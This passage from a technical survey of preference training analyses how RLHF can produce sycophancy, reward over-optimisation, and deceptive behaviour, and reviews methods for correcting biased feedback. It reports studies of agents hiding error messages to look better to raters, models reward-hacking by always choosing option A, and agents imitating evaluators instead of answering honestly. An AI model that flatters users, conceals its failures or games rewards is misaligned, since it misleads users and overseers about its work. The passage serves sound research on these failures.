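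| Behaviour tested | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four others and left one unchanged. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, the largest increase on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, in a stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

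These results contradict the claim that preference training always increases sycophancy, but not the theorems, which allow sycophancy to rise or fall. Percentage points can also understate the effect when the starting rate is high. In the restaurant example, the log-odds of agreement increase by the pressure multiplied by the reward lead. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, an increase of 0.72 in log-odds. The same increase would take a model from 30% to 47%. This comparison is rough because each score is an average over many prompts.

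The preference data may matter more than the training stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds that OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during preference training. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half that increase, whereas all six methods that contrasted chosen with rejected answers matched or exceeded it. The paper concludes that the policy learned a difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. The way developers construct preference pairs can therefore increase sycophancy even without human bias.

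Different tests also measure different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every version with further training changed its answer more often. Yao and colleagues also distinguish how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Further training makes models hold their answers more firmly, so a model with further training may change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

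Together, these studies suggest that earlier training often determines the starting agreement rate. The policy formula uses that rate as an input and describes how a reward changes it.

### Over-optimisation without human bias

A reward model trained on perfect labels can also fail when a policy is optimised against it. Over-optimisation occurs when further training against a reward model lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons without error, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

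The gold score first rose and then fell as pressure increased. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N selection
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

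Random error in the reward cannot fully explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Optimisation then partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. If the true score and the noise have equal spread, half of the apparent gain is real. But the true score keeps rising, however strong the optimisation. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the model scores such answers less reliably.

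Over-optimisation and rater bias call for different responses.

| | Over-optimisation with perfect labels | A bias that raters share |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reward is wrong | Mostly on unfamiliar answers | On familiar answers too |
| When harm begins | After an initial improvement | Immediately, on the affected prompts |
| More comparisons | Help | Make the reward model copy the bias more precisely |
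| Stopping early | Can keep most of the gain | Limits the harm but does not reverse it |

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons also works better against over-optimisation than against bias in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into several rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log(number of rounds) to the gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. But if the new comparisons come from people with the same bias, each new reward model will learn it again.

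Researchers later found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to the growing difference between the answers that raters compared and those the policy writes as training continues. It shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

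None of these results measures the effect of human bias. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. A gold model's labels match the target preference by definition, while people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The 2024 study used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, so it could not detect a bias that GPT-4 shares with the raters.

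The same gap affects advice about how much to optimise. Aouad and colleagues, who also used a gold model, recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. This is sound if extra comparisons make the reward more accurate. But extra comparisons from biased raters increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking, and the rule then allows more optimisation towards it. In the restaurant example, moving from 30% agreement to 100% takes a KL divergence of only 1.2, which the rule would allow with as few as four relevant comparisons.

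## Results that grant perfect feedback

The advice to optimise harder as comparisons accumulate assumes that the comparisons are accurate. Zhu and colleagues' proof that fitted scores approach the true ones assumes that raters err only at random. If either assumption fails, the conclusion that depends on it may still be true in a particular case, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

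Other theorists assume perfect feedback as a concession to the developer, and prove that training can fail even with ideal raters. The fact that real raters are biased does not refute these results. If no training method works for perfect raters, then no method works for every kind of rater, because perfect raters are one kind.

This argument has a gap, because raters with Bradley–Terry noise can be more informative than perfect ones. A developer who knows that raters have exactly this noise can use a method that fails for perfect raters. An impossibility proof for noiseless comparisons therefore does not automatically cover noisy ones.

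### Knowing the order but not the sizes

Zhao and colleagues grant the developer unlimited, error-free comparisons, including new ones during training. Their target preference is for the answer with the higher utility.

In their model of training, a language model acquires a fixed set of abilities in pretraining, and later training only changes which abilities it uses for which prompts. The language model turns each prompt into an internal representation, which determines how likely it is to use each ability. If two prompts have the same representation, the language model must treat them alike.

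The table gives numbers for an example from the paper, in which a model cannot distinguish between three equally common prompts and must use one ability for all of them.

| Ability | Utility on prompt 1 | Utility on prompt 2 | Utility on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C is the best choice, but A beats C on two of the three prompts and beats B on two. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores A about 0.47 higher than C. Standard RLHF here gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an ability one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2.

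No method could reliably do better using only these comparisons. If C were worth 0.6 instead of 0.9 on the first two prompts, all nine comparisons would come out the same way, but A would be best, with a total of 2 against C's 1.7.

Theorem 3.3 generalises the example. For any starting model and any training method, there is a utility function for which the best possible routing beats the trained model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities. The result holds when there are far more prompts than abilities or representations, even if the utilities of all abilities add up to 1 on every prompt.

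A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 abilities and must again use one for everything. Prompts fall into ten equally common groups, and a different ability ranks first in each. Any training method must give at least one of these ten top-ranked abilities a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that ability is worth 1 on its own group, where every other ability is worth almost nothing, and that all 100 abilities are worth about 0.01 each on the other nine groups. Always using that ability would give an average value of 0.109, while always using any other would give 0.009. The training method achieves at most about 0.019, less than a fifth of what was possible. The developer could not have detected this problem from the comparisons, because they show which ability ranks first in each group but not by how much.

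A real model can tell some prompts apart, so the full proof has to rule out the possibility that it avoids the problem by routing each prompt to the right ability. Zhao and colleagues show that there is always a way to sort the prompts into groups that look alike to the model but each need a different ability. Whatever routing the model learns, it uses its abilities in nearly the same proportions on every group.

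### Which noise reveals the sizes

Noisy raters could help the developer avoid the mistake in the three-prompt example. If they follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, with one unit of utility equal to one point of log-odds, they pick A over C 52% of the time on each of the first two prompts but only 38% on the third. C then wins about 52% of all its comparisons with A, and the fitted scores put C first.

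Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for noisy raters, Theorem 3.4, using a different formula:

P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / ( u(A) + u(B) )

This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but the log-odds now equal the difference in log utilities. Comparisons determine only the ratio of two utilities on the same prompt, not how much that prompt matters. In both cases in the table, raters pick A 75% of the time on prompt 1 and 25% on prompt 2.

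| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: utility of A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Case 1: utility of B | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Case 2: utility of A | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Case 2: utility of B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

A model that must use one ability for both prompts should choose A in the first case and B in the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases from any number of comparisons. With this noise, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the number of abilities, rather than to its square root. The factor is larger because Theorem 3.4 covers settings where some prompts offer much less utility than others.

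The theorem is consistent with the earlier proofs that the sizes of gaps in utility can be inferred from noise, because those proofs assume that log-odds equal differences in utility, which puts every prompt on the same scale. Raters' choices fit equally well with or without this assumption, so the developer has to decide whether to make it. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that noise is very informative about the strength of preferences in reasoning tasks.

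Both theorems apply to feedback that consists only of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor by adding a few numerical scores, whose number is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of abilities. This guarantee assumes that the scores are accurate.

### Doubts about the routing model

Zhao and colleagues support the idea of fixed abilities with three findings from other researchers: models improve when they learn from reasoning examples that contain errors, reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and models already show reasoning behaviours before any later training. These findings suggest that later training often draws out existing abilities, but they don't show that it never creates new ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is actively debated.

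The theorem depends even more on the model's inability to tell prompts apart. If the model in the example could recognise prompt 3, it would use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3. It could learn this from noiseless comparisons alone, because the best ability on each prompt wins all its comparisons. The sizes of the gaps matter only when the model has to use the same ability on several prompts.

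Reasoning models offer some evidence that this happens. They often backtrack, abandoning a line of thought to try another. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers, and it judged that the vast majority served no purpose. R1 apparently cannot predict when backtracking will help, so it backtracks often as a precaution. Backtracking would then resemble ability C, slightly worse than a direct answer on easy problems and much better on hard ones.

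Zhao and colleagues also used Gemini as the rater on 50 reasoning questions, where it chose between two correct answers, only one of which backtracked. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Those choices may all be right, since a direct answer is easier to read, but training on them would discourage backtracking, which is useful. However, the test left out pairs in which backtracking had led to the only correct answer. Real preference data would include some of these pairs, and they would favour backtracking.

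The theorem also describes a worst case, proving that some utility function causes a large loss but not that people's preferences resemble that function. Nobody knows how many separate abilities a language model has, so the square root cannot be turned into an estimate.

### Disagreement without error

The same arithmetic applies to people if three equally large groups of raters replace the three prompts in the first table, and A, B and C are answers to one prompt. Every rater reports their own preference perfectly. A wins most comparisons, although C would give the three groups more satisfaction in total. A is correct if the target preference is whatever most people prefer in each comparison, but if the target is the greatest total satisfaction, A is wrong despite the perfect reports.

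Zhao and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang with the general result that, when raters disagree, every method of learning from their preferences can fall short of the best policy by some minimum factor. More careful raters would not remove this loss, because it comes from reconciling their different preferences.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that disagreement can do more damage when raters see more than two answers at once. Suppose 60% of people like short answers, 40% like detailed ones, and nobody cares which of two short answers they get. If raters see one answer of each kind, the short one wins 60% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. If they instead pick a favourite from two short answers and one detailed answer, people who like short answers split their votes, so each short answer gets 30% and the detailed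 one gets 40%. For longer lists, developers usually assume that an answer's chance of winning is proportional to exp(reward), so the reward model scores the detailed answer higher by log(40/30), or 0.29.

The formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (the IIA of the title), which means that adding a third answer does not change the ratio between the first two answers' chances of being chosen. People's choices between texts violate this assumption because many texts are nearly interchangeable.

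Xu and colleagues prove when the majority loses. Let ζ be the share of the starting model's answers that are of the popular kind, and let n be the number of answers each rater sees. For n of 3 or more, the reward model favours the unpopular kind, given enough data, if the popular kind's share of supporters is below

F(ζ) = ( ζ − ζⁿ ) / ( 1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ )

If the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, this threshold is 60% with three answers, 66% with four and 78% with ten. With two answers it is always 50%, so any majority exceeds it. With more than two, the threshold rises as the starting model writes more popular answers, because those answers split the majority's votes. In the paper's version of RLHF, the KL penalty fades as data accumulate, so when the majority is below the threshold, the trained model ends up writing only the unpopular kind. A fixed penalty would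 make the change less extreme.

To test this, Xu and colleagues collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered briefly, and GPT-4 gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. These simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw two answers or four. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. One trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers was less than 50% accurate and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The results cover only one prompt and no human raters, but they show that the reversal can occur in a real reward model.

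Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a choice from a longer list into several pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The simplest version, which records the chosen answer as beating each of the others, fails in the example with three answers. Choosing the detailed answer adds two wins over short answers, while choosing a short answer adds only one win over the detailed answer, so the detailed answer wins 57% of the comparisons between detailed and short answers. If raters ranked all three answers, the short ones would correctly win 60%.

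Some training methods can fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, adjusts the policy until the relative probabilities of two texts match raters' choices between them. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another, and there are 10 ways to phrase the preferred answer but 100 ways to phrase the other. Each phrasing of the preferred answer becomes 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other, but because the other has ten times as many phrasings, the policy gives the preferred answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are usually more ways to phrase them.

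These reversals are faults in particular methods, so they do not prove that every method must fail. A developer can avoid them by showing people pairs and fitting a reward model in the usual way, or by modelling more accurately how people choose from lists.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who have sound values but an incomplete view. The target preference is for the sequence of events with the higher total reward. The rater sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the expected reward under that belief. Her choices also contain Bradley–Terry noise.

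In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. Installing the first package, a set of drivers, is worth 1 point. The agent may then try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. Half of these attempts succeed. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure then subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because the rater would rather know about it.

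When an agent hides a failure, it leaves the same log as if it had installed the drivers and stopped. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The hidden failure would be worth −5 in total and stopping after the drivers would be worth 1, so she values the log at the average, −2. A failure she can see is worth −4, so hiding it makes the agent look better.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as the rater judges it |
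|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second package and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF learns the rater's judgement and trains the agent to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and she overestimates its results by more. In this example, she overestimates them by 1.5 points, compared with zero for the best policy. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

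The rater in this example is far from gullible. Honest reporting would look better only if she were more than 83% sure that such a log concealed a failure. In simulations, the agent changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion causes a different failure, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Suppose only 10% of attempts to install the second package succeed, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying the second package and reporting errors earns −2.5 on average, which the rater judges accurately. RLHF therefore trains the agent to try the second package, even though this usually fails, because the rater can see the result.

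Theorem 4.5 states that at least one of these failures must occur if the log depends only on what happened, the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof uses the fact that the apparent reward minus the true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent reward and lowers the true reward. The difference therefore grows, so the average overestimate must have risen or the average underestimate must have fallen.

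The rater's comparisons contain a systematic error relative to true reward, even though nothing is wrong with her values. The error would disappear if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, because she would then know how often a log that shows no errors means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues consider that combination unrealistic.

Even a developer who knows exactly what raters see and believe may be unable to recover the true reward. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If raters think each is equally likely, their comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both true values are 11, but values of 1 for a success without suppression and 21 for a success with it would produce the same comparisons, and a policy trained on those values would suppress errors. In four simulated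 cases, building the rater's beliefs into reward learning led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the comparisons were ambiguous in this way.

### A correct reward that fits two goals

Even raters who see everything and never err can judge only what happens in training. If every user in the training prompts is right about the facts, a policy that checks the facts earns the same reward as one that simply agrees with the user. The two policies differ only when a user is wrong, like the restaurant owner with a mistake in her forecast. Perfect feedback could therefore produce a sycophantic model even if no comparison favoured sycophancy.

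Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralisation as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. It can happen even when the developer has specified the reward correctly. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learns to play a video game in which it has to collect a coin. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the agent received a reward if and only if it got the coin, which in training always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end.

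In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the same failure in language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

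| Model | Training data | Correct answers | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Options shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct answer always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Options shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Correct answer always A | 31% | 94% |

Some of the models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, a check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning found this on 19% of questions, while an AI judge found it on 66%, so its frequency is uncertain. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not take the shortcut under the same reward, which suggests that the outcome depends on the model as well as the feedback.

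The bias also sometimes persisted after Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some models recovered almost completely, but two of the runs with the smaller Qwen2.5 model in the table still chose A about 84% of the time in a small test of 50 general-knowledge questions on subjects outside the training data. These experiments checked answers automatically instead of using human comparisons, so they isolate the effect of the training examples from rater error.

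Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this concern into an impossibility theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They want an honest agent, which gives the answer it considers most probable, but worry about getting one that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in training, but would miss some subtle bugs outside it. The two agents give identical answers on the training examples and differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

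Their Theorem 5.2 covers training methods that depend only on how well an agent performs and have no preference among agents that perform perfectly. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. This result assumes perfect feedback in training, and the conclusion is worse without it. Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent imitates the evaluator, because honest answers would receive less reward. A consistent bias towards agreement would presumably count as such a mistake.

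Theorem 5.2 establishes a possibility but not its probability. Real training methods favour some policies over others that score equally well, which may make honesty more or less likely. The proof also assumes agents that respond optimally to any change in their environment, which no real system does. The theorem still shows that perfect scores in training do not by themselves imply honest behaviour elsewhere.

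Developers can reduce the risk of goal misgeneralisation by training on situations where the intended goal and other plausible goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies methods that focus training on situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. The paper proves that this prevents goal misgeneralisation if training works ideally, and it reports that practical versions are more robust than ordinary training. For a sycophantic model, the useful situations would be those in which the user is wrong. But a developer needs an accurate reward to measure the shortfall there, so the approach again assumes good feedback, this time on the prompts where raters are most easily misled.

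## Ways to correct biased feedback

Raters' votes alone are not enough to determine how biased the raters are, so every correction needs additional information. The penalty on agreement, for example, requires a way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. Other methods rely on an AI model that looks for signs of bias, a small set of trusted labels, a limit on how many labels are wrong, or feedback from a source other than people. Each method replaces the assumption that feedback is unbiased with an assumption about the additional information it uses.

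### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues adjust the rationality parameter, the multiplier on the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. They call it β, though it has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Developers usually use one value for a whole dataset, but Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

β = σ( k · (θ − D) )

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D increases. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

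Suppose three raters get the Linda problem wrong and one gets it right. If β is 1 for everyone, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by log 3, or about 1.1. If β is instead 0.05 for the three wrong picks and 0.95 for the right one, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged the smaller set. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged the larger one by picking the more biased of two answers, shown in both orders. The researchers checked Mistral on 20 annotated examples of each bias and reversed its scores for any bias where it usually picked the wrong answer.

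Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers assigned the preference labels themselves, without human raters, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of the two question sets, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with a fixed β cut that to under 2% at every value tested, while training with an adjustable β raised it to 67.6%. When five labels in six were biased, the adjustable β still reached 53.5%. On the smaller set, it reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant.

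The judge has to assess the rater's choice as well as the question. One variant of the method based the weight only on whether the question was likely to bias the rater. It scored 9.4% on the smaller set, no better than the 9.9% without correction, because it discounted accurate choices as much as biased ones.

The correction depends heavily on accurate detection. On the larger set, Mistral identified the biased answer 82% of the time, but its accuracy varied between biases. For the 21 biases where it exceeded 85%, the correction raised the share of right answers by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where it was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the scores until the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, and calculated that the weights would still do more good than harm. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random noise. A judge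 that consistently mistakes a bias for good reasoning would discount the accurate comparisons, and only the annotated examples guard against that.

Horter and colleagues' method assumes that an AI model can recognise each bias better than chance. It also needs some raters to choose correctly, because a low β can remove a comparison's influence but cannot reverse it. In their experiments, identifying the biased answer also identified the better one. They compared their method with fixed and random weights, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much the simulated human labels added. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI model overrules people's stated preferences. This is a minor concern for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but a much greater one for questions of taste.

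Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. They adjusted the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback probably matches the rater's true values, and reported that the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

Suppose a developer has 50 comparisons with trusted labels and 5,000 with labels from a cheap but biased source, called the teacher. The teacher picks the more agreeable answer in 62% of the 5,000. It also labels the 50 trusted comparisons and picks the more agreeable answer in 60% of them, compared with 40% in the trusted labels. Subtracting this 20-point difference from 62% gives a corrected figure of 42%. But 50 comparisons give only a rough estimate of the difference, so subtracting all of it removes a systematic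 error and adds a random one. Subtracting only part of the difference may give a more accurate figure.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this reasoning to gradients, the directions in which a batch of labels would push a model's parameters. At each training step, the algorithm computes three of them: H from the trusted labels, T from the teacher's labels on the same comparisons, and T′ from the teacher's labels on the large set. It then updates the model with

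T + a · (H − T) + b · (T′ − T)

The number a determines how much of the teacher's measured error to correct. If the teacher's bias is B, the remaining bias is (1 − a) · B, which disappears when a = 1. The number b determines how heavily to use the large set. It affects only random error, because T and T′ have the same average. Earlier methods fixed a at 1 to keep the estimate unbiased, whereas ABC-Align adjusts both numbers during training to reduce the total error. When the cheap set is very large, the best value of a is

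a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of trusted labels and S is the part of their variation that the teacher's labels do not predict. With S = 1 and 50 trusted labels, the best a is 0.33 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.98 for a bias of 1. With 5,000 trusted labels, it is 0.98 even for the smaller bias.

Frankel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They used a true reward with 20 features to generate 50 noisy trusted comparisons. The teacher labelled 5,000 more using the same reward shifted in one fixed direction, so its errors were systematic. When the shift was small, ABC-Align did nearly as well as training on the teacher's labels alone, and better than both training on the trusted labels alone and the methods that fix a at 1. As the shift grew, ABC-Align relied more on the trusted labels, and its accuracy declined gradually. The gains were largest on pairs with similar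 true rewards, where 50 labels provide little information.

They then trained reward models on a public preference dataset in which 5% of comparisons kept their trusted labels. Other models labelled the rest, and the labels from at least one of them differed from people's labels mainly over style, such as length and formatting. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction (a = 1) | ABC-Align |
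|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The extra 5 points in the last row are puzzling. A teacher that agrees with people only half the time provides no information about which answer they prefer, so in theory ABC-Align should do about as well as the trusted labels alone. The gain may be luck or a side effect of training.

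The method assumes that the trusted labels are unbiased and come from the same mix of prompts as the rest. In this experiment the trusted labels were people's preferences, so any liking those people had for agreement would pass uncorrected into the reward model. *DeDPO* (2026), which corrects AI-generated labels for image models, also treats human preference as the truth. It reports that the AI labeller disagrees with people in systematic ways, and argues that correcting these disagreements requires information about the true distribution.

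A developer could instead treat ordinary raters as the biased teacher and have experts, given time and reference material, label the trusted set. Frankel and colleagues did not test this. In their closest experiment, which used school mathematics problems, a program checked answers to some prompts and a noisy reward model scored the others. With 5% of prompts checked, the trained model solved 72.1% of new problems, and full correction did slightly worse. Experts would also have to label the kinds of prompt on which raters are biased, not only those that are easy to check.

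### Tolerating a limited share of wrong labels

A third group of methods assumes only that there are not too many errors, without trying to explain them. The outside information they need is the share of wrong labels, or an upper limit on it. Some of these methods can handle errors that are all biased in the same direction, but only if accurate labels still outweigh the biased ones in the cases that matter.

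The simplest method assumes that a known share ε of labels flipped at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for direct preference optimisation as

[ (1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts what the flipped labels contribute on average. If 20% of labels flip, an answer that should win 62% of comparisons wins 57%, and the corrected loss recovers the 62%. When the flip rate ε reaches 0.5, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero.

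Correcting for random label flips makes the bias worse when raters systematically favor agreeable answers. In the restaurant example, biased raters choose the answer that corrects the owner in 38% of comparisons. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels were flipped at random would conclude that the true figure is 30%, which increases the agreeable answer's reward lead from 0.5 to 0.87.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees against a much worse kind of error, in which an attacker reads the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including all in the same direction. Its general approach has three steps.

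1. Fit the reward, drop the share ε of comparisons that it explains worst, refit, and repeat until the fit stops improving noticeably.
2. Collect all the rewards that remain plausible given the data and the possible corruption.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those rewards.

If the data cover every relevant feature well, the upper limit on the policy's shortfall is nearly proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions on coverage, the limit grows with the square root or fourth root of ε. When ε is 1%, these roots are 10% and 32%. Collecting more data does not remove the part of the limit that depends on ε. The proofs also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the uncorrupted comparisons contain only random error.

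A serious bias can correspond to a small ε, the fraction of corrupted labels. Suppose a lean towards agreement affects 10% of comparisons, and in those, annotators choose the correction 38% of the time instead of 62%. An attacker could produce the same shift by changing 24% of those labels, or 2.4% of the dataset. The robustness guarantee would then apply, but it limits average loss, so a policy could agree with every false belief and stay within the limit. The limit is also looser for features that the comparisons rarely test. With a flexible reward model, dropping the comparisons it fits worst might even strengthen the bias, because once the model favours agreement on these prompts, it fits worst the comparisons where annotators chose the correction.

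Luo and colleagues go further by allowing the algorithm to reverse labels. Each comparison has a weight w between 0 and 1, and if the current fit gives the recorded pick a probability p, the model treats that probability as

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

One method gives each label a weight. A label with a weight of 1 is used as given, one with 0.5 is ignored, and one with 0 is reversed. Training starts with an ordinary fit, lowers the weights of labels that strongly contradict it, and refits. When the researchers flipped 10–30% of the labels used to train a language model, its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew.

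Their consistency proof allows errors to depend on the answers' features, so it covers systematic bias, but only if the first fit points in the right direction. A model with every label and every weight reversed would fit the data equally well, so the starting point determines which of the two solutions the algorithm reaches. On prompts where biased raters form the majority, the first fit favours the wrong answer, and the algorithm may treat the accurate minority's labels as errors. Luo and colleagues also describe a method called FA-DPO, which uses features of the comparison to predict the chance that its label was flipped. It can represent systematic bias, but its guarantee holds only if the developer has chosen the right model of the errors.

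Another approach is to remove the pairs whose labels would affect training most if someone flipped them, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does. An attacker who only flips labels cannot hide such a pair, because its potential effect depends on the difference between the two answers and not on which one is labelled as better. However, the defence also discards good labels, which introduces error even when nobody has attacked the data.

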